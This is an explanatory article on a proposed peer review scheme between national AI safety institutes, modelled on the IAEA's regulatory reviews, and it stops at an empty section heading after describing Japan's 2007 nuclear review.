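# Peer review between AI safety institutes on the model of nuclear regulatory reviews

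## The AI institutes, their network and the idea of reviewing them

Peer review between AI safety institutes is an idea for checking the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Officials from several countries' institutes would visit another institute at its government's request, compare its work with an agreed text, and report what they found. The idea is modelled on reviews run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation that writes international nuclear safety standards. Since 2006 its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) has sent teams of foreign regulators to examine national nuclear regulators, but only at the government's request.

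It is unclear whether the same method would work among AI institutes. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence or shut a reactor, and an IRRS team looks closely at how the regulator uses that authority. Most AI institutes have no such authority. They test models that companies choose to hand over, do research and write guidance. The two best known institutes changed name and direction in 2025.

In peer review between public bodies, the reviewers are officials who do the same job in another country. They read the host's documents, interview its staff, compare what they find with a text that both sides accepted beforehand, and write a report. They cannot punish anyone, so the pressure on the host comes from the report, especially if the host publishes it, and from the chance that the reviewers will return to check what has changed. Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation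 and Development (OECD) have long reviewed each other's foreign aid programmes in this way.

### What an institute does

The UK and the US announced the first institutes in November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work covered research, standards and international cooperation, and centred on evaluations.

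An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers usually get the model from its developer under a voluntary agreement. They then choose a risk, such as help with a cyberattack, set tasks that test for it, run the model on them repeatedly and score the results. The score depends heavily on capability elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Developers therefore often give the US institute versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses the institute. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased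 models.

One of the evaluations that became public concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The US institute concluded that it underperformed on accuracy, security and cost efficiency, among other things, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The value of such a comparison depends on which tasks the testers chose, which rival models they tested, and whether they tried equally hard with each.

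Scoring is harder when the model is an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. In a November 2026 AP news story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the booking exists may pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way. They have to read every step to catch it. Kapoor said no standard process exists yet for this kind of test. Two institutes could therefore test the same agent, each follow its own procedure correctly, and reach opposite results.

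An institute's evaluation is also not a safety certificate. The UK institute does not aim to designate any system as safe, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, and it keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the test. Both practices are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the work.

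### The ten members of the network

The institutes began to cooperate in pairs, with the UK signing partnerships with the US and with Canada. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a network, according to the essay *AI Safety Institutes*, published that year on the OECD's AI policy site. When the network formally launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, Germany and Italy were no longer on the list of members and Kenya had joined.

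The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets out four priorities: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common testing practices (possibly including joint testing exercises), finding shared ways to interpret test results, and sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development. The wording is cautious, with members acting "in line with our mandates" and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The statement does not provide for members to examine one another.

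The ten members differ a good deal in size and legal standing. The table's budget figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore come from Araujo and colleagues, who collected them in 2024 and found the funding of the Japanese and French bodies unclear. The UK and US figures are from 2026.

| Member | Body and host | Legal basis | Main tasks | Staff or budget | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
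| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry and science department | Government decision, November 2025 | Testing, monitoring of risks, advice to regulators | A$29.9 million announced in 2025 | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the innovation ministry | Government programme, 2024 | Research on risks, evaluations | C$50 million | None |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | AI Act (2024) and a Commission decision | Enforcement of the AI Act for general-purpose models, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and fine providers |
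| France | National institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA), under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, January 2025 | Coordination of evaluation work in existing public bodies | Unclear | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a public IT agency under the economy ministry | Government decision, February 2024 | Evaluation methods, guidance, standards | Unclear | None |
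| Kenya | Ministry for information, communications and the digital economy | No AI statute when it joined | Takes part in the network for the government | None found | None known |
| Republic of Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Evaluations, research, policy support | About 30 staff planned at its opening in 2024 | None of its own; the ministry enforces the Act |
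| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated as its institute | Designation, May 2024 | Research, testing methods | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | None |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department | No statute | Evaluations of frontier models, research, advice to government | Roughly $60–80 million a year; over three times the US staff | None |
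| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in NIST, Department of Commerce | No statute | Evaluations, voluntary agreements, voluntary standards | $10 million a year | None |

The EU is the one clear exception in the last column. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. The Office can demand documents from a provider. If the documents leave doubt about compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the provider has to give access. The Commission can then call on the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider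 that breaks the rules or refuses these demands risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even these powers fall short of a nuclear regulator's, because providers don't need a permit before they put a model on the EU market, so the Office acts on models that are already there. The Office is also much broader than the other bodies. Araujo and colleagues note that it regulates the whole AI market in the Union and has an AI safety unit, which is the part that resembles the UK or Japanese institute.

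Other governments can also act against developers, but through bodies other than their AI institutes. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The US institute belongs to that department and seems to have tested a model only days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute's results had little influence on the decision, and attributes the outcome to a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders close to the president. By the same account, the UK institute, which also has no powers, has more influence in government because it gives its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Two institutes without powers can therefore differ more than the legal column of the table suggests.

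The institutes also differ in funding. The US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies some $80 million a year for the UK, while Transformer put the UK budget at almost six times the US one, or a little under $60 million. A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would give the US institute a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Until Congress passes such a law, the executive can rename, redirect or close the institute on its own, and it has already renamed and redirected it.

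### New names and new directions

The UK moved first, in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the body's fourth name in under two years. It had begun in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and spent that autumn as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change at the Munich Security Conference as "the logical next step". Kore and Dhawan report that under its new remit the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave out bias and freedom of speech. The institute also edited its public descriptions of its work, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removing references to unequal outcomes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies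 AI and society, warned that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed.

Testing of frontier models continued as before. Transformer noted that the documents published in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by its US counterpart. A reviewer visiting the UK institute in London would find that it covers fewer subjects than in 2024 but does much the same kind of work on those that remain.

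In the US the break was sharper on paper. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its tasks included help with voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

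Commentators disagreed about how much of this was new. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as the old core mission under a new name. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a departure, because the old institute was to advance the science of AI safety together with academia and civil society, while the new one was to be "industry's primary point of contact" and to represent American interests abroad. Both are partly right, since the evaluations continued under the same agency and on the same voluntary terms, but the people the institute serves changed. The centre also has the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Officials with that instruction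 may not welcome foreign peer reviewers, even ones without any power over American companies.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name in early December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside the research conference NeurIPS. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took the new role of coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists the same ten members as before. Officials explained the new name as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, a phrase quoted in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In substance, the members moved testing, one of their four original priorities, to the front. They announced no new powers, no new duties towards each other and no departures.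 When they met again in Seoul in July 2026, the membership was unchanged and they had completed a first document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The new name may even help a peer review scheme, because governments that no longer agree on what AI safety covers can still agree that a test should measure what it is meant to measure.

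### The US institute in 2026

The US institute changed again in 2026, though its official list of tasks hardly reflects this. In April the White House removed the institute's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in the same month Lutnick invited two White House officials to share in managing the institute: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, from the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

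In May the institute's position seemed to be improving. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

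An executive order on AI innovation and security came out in June, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing unit. Senator Ted Budd's office cited both in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praised the institute as a trusted resource for AI companies and commended its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessment reports that same month. The halt cannot have covered all of the institute's June work, because the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 only on 16 June, and the institute's website still carried a notice of its assessment of that model in November. But members of Congress were asking about the missing reports by August, and in November AP reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

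In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", while defining the two as the same technologies for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By 12 October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late November the tasks listed on its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, were the same as those of June 2025, except that "SI" had replaced "AI".

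The US institute's reporting line may differ in practice from its formal one. In October Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials of the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The institute had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. These accounts of the reporting line all rest on unnamed officials, and the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the institute. If they are accurate, a review team that asked in November 2026 whom the institute reported to would have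 needed to look beyond its formal reporting line.

The institute's role may change again. In the autumn Trump set up a White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. The administration has also encouraged companies to hire outside auditors. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology group Upturn asked AP what role government testing would then play. Reviewers would need the answer before starting, because they cannot judge how well an institute does its job until its role is settled.

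### Has anyone proposed such reviews?

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI institutes to review each other on the IAEA's model. The closest statement in the literature is Kore and Dhawan's remark that there are "discussions about establishing external review mechanisms" to keep institutes accountable to their public mandates. They attribute this to a 2024 OECD text and do not name a proposer, a reviewing body or a nuclear precedent. Their article also describes several joint projects of the network that the members' own statements from 2024 and 2025 do not mention, so the remark is weak evidence that such discussions took place.

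A peer review would examine the government body that tests AI companies' models, rather than the companies themselves. The common calls for "an IAEA for AI" usually refer to an international authority that would inspect companies or their models.

The concerns that might lead someone to propose such reviews have already been published. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that institutes work so closely with industry that their impartiality could suffer, and the fears about the US institute in 2026 concern pressure from its own government. Foreign reviewers could ask about both. They would not answer to the government that pays the host's staff, but they would be less independent of the companies. The UK institute, for example, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as the US institute does, and cannot require companies to provide them. No design for such reviews has been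 published, so anyone judging the idea has to start from the nuclear reviews and see which parts would carry over to institutes like those in the table.

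## How a nuclear regulatory review works, step by step

Every regulatory review follows the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), which replaced a 2013 edition and is the latest version listed in the IAEA's catalogue. The process takes four to seven years, from the government's request to a second visit that checks on progress, but the reviewers spend only a few weeks of that time in the country.

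### Where the reviews came from and why governments ask for them

Before 2006 the IAEA offered several services for reviewing a country's safety laws and its regulator. It merged them into one because they overlapped, according to its service page, *IRRS home*. Its teams carried out 149 review missions between 2006 and 2024. Calls for peer review increased at nuclear safety conferences after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, and the reviews had a separate module on the lessons of the accident until 2018. The IAEA then dropped the module because it had written those lessons into its safety requirements.

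The IAEA conducts a review only at a government's request, but it can recommend one to a government that has not asked and include a draft proposal with the recommendation. The agency considers it good practice to have a full review every ten years and a follow-up mission two to four years after each one.

EU countries have less choice about being reviewed. Under the EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive, amended in 2014, each country must assess its own legal framework and regulator at least once every ten years. It must also invite an international peer review of the relevant parts and report the outcome to the European Commission and the other member states. The directive does not require countries to choose the IAEA, but the IRRS is the obvious way to comply, and the Commission has co-financed it through agreements with the IAEA since 2011. Each government still sends its own request for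 a review.

Governments outside the EU also have reasons to ask for a review. People who do the same job elsewhere compare the regulator's practice with an international text, and its staff can discuss that practice with them. Countries that are building up a nuclear programme get advice on what to put in place first. A less official benefit can come from recommendations that reviewers address to the government instead of the regulator. If a regulator has asked its ministry for more inspectors without success, foreign experts may make the same request in writing.

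### The standard and the modules

The reviewers assess the country against the IAEA's safety standards, which are meant to express an international consensus on what counts as a high level of safety. The standards have three levels. The Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective and principles. The Safety Requirements set conditions for countries to meet, using the word "shall". The Safety Guides explain how to meet them, using "should". How serious a finding is depends largely on whether it is based on a Requirement or a Guide.

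Reviewers work mainly from a Safety Requirements publication called *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, or GSR Part 1. It contains 36 requirements. The first 13 concern the government, the next two international cooperation, and the remaining 21 the regulator. Reviewers also use other requirements on management, radiation protection and emergencies where relevant.

The review divides this material into twelve modules. Each of the 36 requirements belongs to one of the first eleven, so a reviewer who takes on a module knows which requirements to check.

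| Module | What the reviewers examine | Requirements in GSR Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government | National safety policy, the law, the creation and independence of the regulator | 1–7, 9–11, 13 |
| 2. Global safety regime | Treaties, cooperation, exchange of experience | 14–15 |
| 3. Regulator | Organisation, staff, independence in daily work, relations with licence holders and the public | 16–18, 20–22, 35–36 |
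| 4. Management system | How the regulator defines, runs and improves its own processes | 19 |
| 5. Authorization | Licences and other permits, and the proof of safety that applicants must supply | 23–24 |
| 6. Review and assessment | How the regulator checks that proof | 25–26 |
| 7. Inspection | Types of inspection and how the regulator sets priorities | 27–29 |
| 8. Enforcement | Policy and action when a licence holder breaks the rules | 30–31 |
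| 9. Regulations and guides | How the regulator writes, revises and publishes its rules, and what is in them | 32–34 |
| 10. Emergency preparedness and response | Rules for operators' emergency plans, and the regulator's own role | 8 |
| 11. Interface with nuclear security (optional) | Whether safety and security measures get in each other's way | 12 |
| 12. Countries new to nuclear power (optional) | Progress in building a safety system in stages | A separate guide, SSG-16 |

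Modules 1 to 10 are compulsory. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility must formally notify the IAEA, and gets a "limited scope" review unless the omission is minor. The review covers every body with a role in regulation, so a health ministry that controls hospital X-ray equipment may have to take part alongside the nuclear regulator.

For Module 1, the reviewers check that a regulator exists and ask whether the law protects it from political interference, whether it is separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and whether it has enough money and staff. For Modules 5 to 8, the regulator must have the legal authority to issue permits with conditions, to amend, suspend or revoke them, and to inspect and enforce, which most AI institutes cannot do.

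Module 11 covers the overlap between preventing accidents and preventing theft or sabotage. For example, a locked door that keeps intruders out may also keep staff from escaping in an accident. The IAEA still offered the module in the year to June 2025, according to its Director General's report *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

Module 12 is for governments that are considering or preparing a first nuclear power programme. Its guide, SSG-16, lists 200 actions under 20 headings and spreads them over three phases. A country in the first phase can use the review to draw its government's attention to the long-term commitment that nuclear safety requires. In the second phase, reviewers check the country's preparations under each heading, including actions left over from the first. By the third phase, when a reactor may already be under construction, the country should have most of its regulatory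 system in place and normally gets the ordinary full review. Because the review is staged, the IAEA can assess an unfinished regulator without treating everything it lacks as a failure.

The modules can also be used to review organizations other than national governments. In 2024, ten senior regulators reviewed the radiation safety rules that the IAEA applies to its own work, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. However, that review still covered a system of regulation.

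Alongside the modules, every full review includes policy discussions between senior officials on harder questions, such as how to keep a regulator independent or replace an ageing workforce. The host chooses the topics, though the IAEA may propose some. The review team can base recommendations on these discussions only where a topic connects to a safety standard.

### Preparation

The government sends a formal request to the head of the IAEA's nuclear safety and security department, usually two to three years before its preferred date for the review. The IAEA encourages governments to request the follow-up mission at the same time, which means agreeing to a second visit before knowing the findings of the first.

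The IAEA then names a coordinator from its own staff, and the host names a senior official as liaison officer to organise the review on the national side. Hosts can ask for an information meeting, typically held 12 to 18 months before the visit. Thailand's regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace (OAP), requested one before the review it planned for February 2025. *OAP begins a series of IRRS activities* describes the meeting as a chance to discuss the scope and get staff used to the self-assessment.

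The self-assessment is the host's largest task, and the IAEA expects it to take nine months or longer. All the agencies that share the regulatory work take part, using a method and software called SARIS (Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety). Each module has a set of questions drawn from the relevant requirements. The questions cover whether rules exist and whether anybody applies them.

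SARIS has five phases. The host first organises the work, which may involve several ministries. It then answers the questions and attaches documents as evidence. In the third phase, it compares its answers with the requirements and identifies its own weaknesses. In the fourth, it turns these into an initial action plan that sets out who will fix each problem and by when. In the fifth, it carries out the plan, and this work continues after the visit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the current web version, eSARIS, also has components for occupational radiation exposure, for checking regulations against the standards and for new nuclear programmes.

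Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and the IAEA coordinator meet the host for about two days, usually at the regulator's headquarters. They check progress on the self-assessment, settle the scope and the policy topics, and discuss which sites to visit and how to deal with the press. Both sides then sign terms of reference.

At least two months before the visit, the host sends the IAEA its "advance reference material", which includes the self-assessment, the initial action plan, a summary for each module and the main safety laws. Reviewers may also get a typical licence, an organisation chart with staff numbers, and lists of last year's inspections and enforcement actions. The host has to translate the essential documents into English because the IAEA conducts every review in that language. It must also mark confidential information clearly. Reviewers work under confidentiality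 agreements, and the coordinator decides whether any part of the report belongs in a confidential annex.

The IAEA can postpone the visit if the papers arrive late or are too poor to review. It treats this as a last resort, but postponement is the strongest leverage it has in the process. It needs that leverage because the review depends on the host's self-assessment. The IAEA describes the visit as a peer verification of the host's own findings, and reviewers spend less than two weeks in the country, which is too short to assess its regulatory system from scratch. A poor self-assessment is therefore likely to lead to a superficial review.

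A host might be tempted to hide its weaknesses, so the IAEA tries to encourage candour by giving credit for it. When the reviewers reach a conclusion that the host had already reached, the report and its executive summary both acknowledge this. The host still gets the recommendation, but readers can see that it had found the problem itself and planned a remedy.

### The team

The IAEA's standard team for a full review, including its own staff, has 12 people for a country with no nuclear power plants, 16 for one with fewer than five reactor units and 21 for one with five or more. The team leader and usually the deputy are regulators from member states. The leader normally doesn't review a module, so that they can oversee the whole review.

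The IAEA picks the review team in consultation with the host country and has to avoid conflicts of interest. Nobody from the host country can be on the team. Ideally, at least half of the reviewers have been through a review before, as reviewers or hosts. The rest should be newcomers with IAEA training. The IAEA admits that finding enough leaders and experts each year is a continuous challenge.

These rules prevent the most obvious bias, but reviewers may still have ties to the host. Nuclear regulators meet often, and a reviewer's own agency may be the next to be reviewed. The host also has a say in choosing the team, which could make the team friendlier. The IAEA deliberately accepts some of this closeness because it wants reviewers to learn from the host as well as advise it.

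### The visit

The visit lasts 9 to 15 days. At least two weeks before it starts, each reviewer sends the team leader written first impressions of the papers. The team meets to compare these impressions on the Sunday before work starts, and on Monday it holds an entrance meeting with the regulator's managers and government officials. There the leader explains that the visit is "not an inspection or audit" but a peer review done in cooperation with the host.

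The reviewers read documents, interview people and watch the regulator at work. Interviews are supposed to be an exchange between professionals, with time for the host's staff to explain themselves. Reviewers also talk to other government departments, research institutes, licence holders and technical support organisations (expert bodies that do analysis for a regulator).

Some of the team visit sites such as a power station or a hospital to observe national inspectors at work. The reviewers do not assess the facility, and its staff should know this beforehand. The reviewers also interview the facility's senior manager about relations with the regulator. The IAEA prefers the host's regulator to stay out of interviews with licence holders, so that the licence holders can speak freely.

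In the standard programme, the reviewers begin interviews on Monday afternoon of the first week and hand in written preliminary findings on Wednesday afternoon. They discuss policy on Friday and draft the report on Saturday. In the second week, the host reads the draft and comments in writing, the two sides discuss any remaining disagreements, and the visit ends with an exit meeting on Friday. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from a few working days, so the review depends heavily on the papers sent in advance.

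Every evening the team meets to compare observations and agree on possible findings. The host's liaison officer is expected to attend. The officer's presence prevents misunderstandings, and the host is rarely surprised at the end of the review. But reviewers have to discuss their doubts about the host in front of one of its senior officials, and some may speak less freely.

### From a requirement to a finding

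Each of the team's findings is a recommendation, a suggestion or a good practice. The team must make a recommendation whenever it finds that the arrangements needed to meet a safety requirement are missing, incomplete or badly implemented. If no requirement is breached but the regulator could work better, the team may make a suggestion. A good practice is an arrangement clearly better than those generally seen elsewhere, which other countries might copy.

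Recommendations use the wording "the regulatory body should" or "the Government should", while suggestions use "should consider". The report presents each finding in a box with three fields: the observed fact, the passage of the standards the finding is based on, and the finding itself. A reader who disagrees with a finding can therefore tell whether they dispute the fact, the standard or the reasoning that connects them.

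According to the IAEA, staffing was among the areas that received the most recommendations and suggestions in the missions of 2018 to 2022. Suppose a country's regulator has posts for 30 inspectors but has filled only 20. The IAEA's Requirement 18 covers the regulator's staffing and competence, and the self-assessment includes questions on it. The regulator answers that it has ten vacancies, attaches its staff list and training plan, and promises in its initial action plan to recruit.

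The reviewer for Module 3 reads these papers and asks the head of inspection why the posts are empty. The head of inspection says that industry pays better. A colleague on Module 7 compares the planned inspections with those carried out and finds that some were not done. On a site visit he watches one inspector doing work meant for two, and the plant's manager tells him that inspections are often late. The papers, the interviews and the observation all suggest that the regulator has too few inspectors.

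At the evening meeting, the two reviewers agree that the shortage of inspectors explains the missed inspections. To avoid repetition, the team puts the finding under Module 3, where it matters most, and refers to it in the chapter on inspection. The first field of the box states that the regulator has too few qualified inspectors for its programme and mentions the host's recruitment plan. The second field cites Requirement 18, and the third contains the recommendation. The team addresses the recommendation to the regulator if the regulator can solve the problem with its own budget, but can address it to the government if the regulator needs a higher pay scale.

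The team leader then checks that the recommendation is specific, measurable and achievable. For a problem that will take years to solve, the team adds interim goals, such as a date for agreeing the new pay scale. The leader should also make sure that recommendations to a government are realistic, which makes action more likely but may tempt a team to ask for less than the requirement calls for.

If the same regulator had filled its posts but trained its recruits in an outdated way, the reviewers might find that it met the requirement but fell short of a Safety Guide, and would then make a suggestion. It is not always clear whether a regulator has met a requirement, since "sufficient" staff is a matter of judgement, and one of the IAEA officials on the team notes requirements that reviewers seem to interpret differently.

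The IAEA warns against ranking countries by number of findings, because regulatory systems differ too much and the team has more to find in a country with many reactors and a wide review. The agency also accepts that there is no absolute measure of whether a regulatory system is adequate. The team can tell a government which requirements it does not meet, but not how safe its reactors are.

### The report, the action plan and the return

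The team hands over a preliminary report before it leaves. The host can correct factual and editorial errors but cannot change the recommendations and suggestions. The IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments.

For the first 90 days, the host government controls distribution of the report beyond the review team and the IAEA staff concerned. The IAEA then publishes the report unless the host asks to keep it restricted. A government embarrassed by the findings may well ask, although refusing publication could itself attract attention.

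The host then updates its initial action plan to cover the new findings. It alone decides whether to carry out the plan. If the government asks, the IAEA can offer training or send experts to advise, but this help does not replace the follow-up mission.

The follow-up mission should take place two to four years after the first visit. The country may have had too little time to change anything before then, and the review loses much of its effect if the follow-up comes later. A typical follow-up team for a country with a large nuclear programme has 11 members, preferably including the original leader and some of the original reviewers. The host reports on each finding at least two months in advance, and the team again checks the report through documents, interviews and observation.

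The team then marks each finding as open, closed, or closed "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion in due time". In the invented country, the recommendation would remain open if the regulator had only advertised the posts. If it had hired eight inspectors and had money and a schedule for the last two, the team could close the recommendation on the basis of progress. If all 30 were in place and trained, the team would simply close it. A count of closed findings can therefore include findings on which work was unfinished. In rare cases, the team may also amend or close a finding because a reorganisation has made it irrelevant.

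If the IAEA revises a requirement after the first visit, the follow-up team still judges the areas reviewed on that visit against the old text and only encourages the host to adopt the new one. This is fair to the host, which planned its work around the original finding. But in a field whose standards change quickly, the team could close a finding against an outdated text.

A government can also ask the follow-up team to look at new subjects. The next full review, ideally ten years after the last, returns to any issues that remain unresolved. The IAEA's public page, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, says only that states "are encouraged" to invite the follow-up mission. If a government never does, the IAEA can remind it but cannot send the team.

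## What nuclear regulatory reviews have changed

The main evidence on what regulatory reviews change comes from follow-up missions, in which a returning team records what the host country did about each finding. In 2019, IAEA reviewers gave the UK 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. A team returned in January 2024 and closed 19 of the 24 recommendations. Reviewers also found that Spain had dealt with the findings of its 2018 review.

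The team that visited Japan in January 2020 closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from a 2016 review, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). Japan had also had a review in 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, but it never invited a follow-up mission for that one. The reports from before and after the accident make it possible to trace the same problems over more than twelve years.

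### What the 2007 team saw

In 2007 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. It was attached to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the prime minister, did a second check of NISA's licensing reviews and wrote many of the guides that NISA applied. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical support organisation, carried out some of the inspections.

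Japan had built this system largely in response to failures. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, and the government then strengthened the commission and tightened the law. It created NISA in 2001 as part of a wider reorganisation of the ministries. It set up JNES in 2003, after it emerged that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had falsified safety records. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its report on the Fukushima accident, covers this history.

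The review team visited Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007. It had ten senior regulators from nine countries, plus IAEA staff, and was led by André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator. At Japan's request, the review covered only power plants, and it left out radiation protection. Japan had more than 50 reactors by 2011. The IAEA's current rules would call for a larger team and a longer visit.

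IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes a programme that left little time to look beyond what the host presented. From Monday to Wednesday, Japanese officials presented each topic and the reviewers commented. On Thursday, four reviewers spent the day at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant while the others interviewed officials and industry bodies in Tokyo. NISA had the draft report by Friday lunchtime. During a preparatory visit in February, the reviewers had said they needed "sufficient contact with reality" and had named local governments and non-governmental organisations among the people to meet, but neither group appears on the final list of visits.

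The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions and recorded 17 good practices. It called the government's habit of updating its laws after incidents "highly commendable". It also praised NISA's communication with the public, its recruitment and training, its clear instructions to licence applicants and its thorough investigation of major events.

The team applied a requirement that a regulator be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology. It concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of METI's energy agency, and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. It did not address whether NISA, as part of METI, could be independent of METI as a whole, although it noted that the ministry promoted nuclear energy, that NISA acted on authority delegated by the METI minister, and that the minister signed the licences. It also described a group of NISA staff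 who had joined METI after university and would spend their careers moving between its departments. The team seems to have been reassured by a law that required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

The reviewers were more critical of the division of labour. They wrote that the responsibilities of the three bodies "seem intertwined", and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission, especially in writing safety guides. They also recommended that NISA take main responsibility for regulations and guides.

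The team was also worried about staffing. NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, and JNES another 460, but the government planned to cut administrative posts by 5% by 2010. Most staff changed jobs every two or three years, which made it hard to build up expertise. The team recommended that NISA draw up a plan showing the minimum staff it needed, and suggested that it change how it rotated staff, especially senior managers.

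Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them inspect, interview people and request certain information only during set periods. Outside those periods, they sometimes relied on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that inspectors have authority to inspect at any time. It also asked NISA to clarify its power to shut down a badly run plant, since the law was clear only about shutdowns for faulty equipment.

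The part of the review most relevant to the coming accident dealt with severe accidents, those worse than a plant's design allows for. Japan had no legal rules on them because it considered prevention enough to keep its plants safe. NISA had pressed operators to prepare for such accidents, but their preparations were voluntary. The team suggested, rather than recommended, that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.

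### Between the review and the accident

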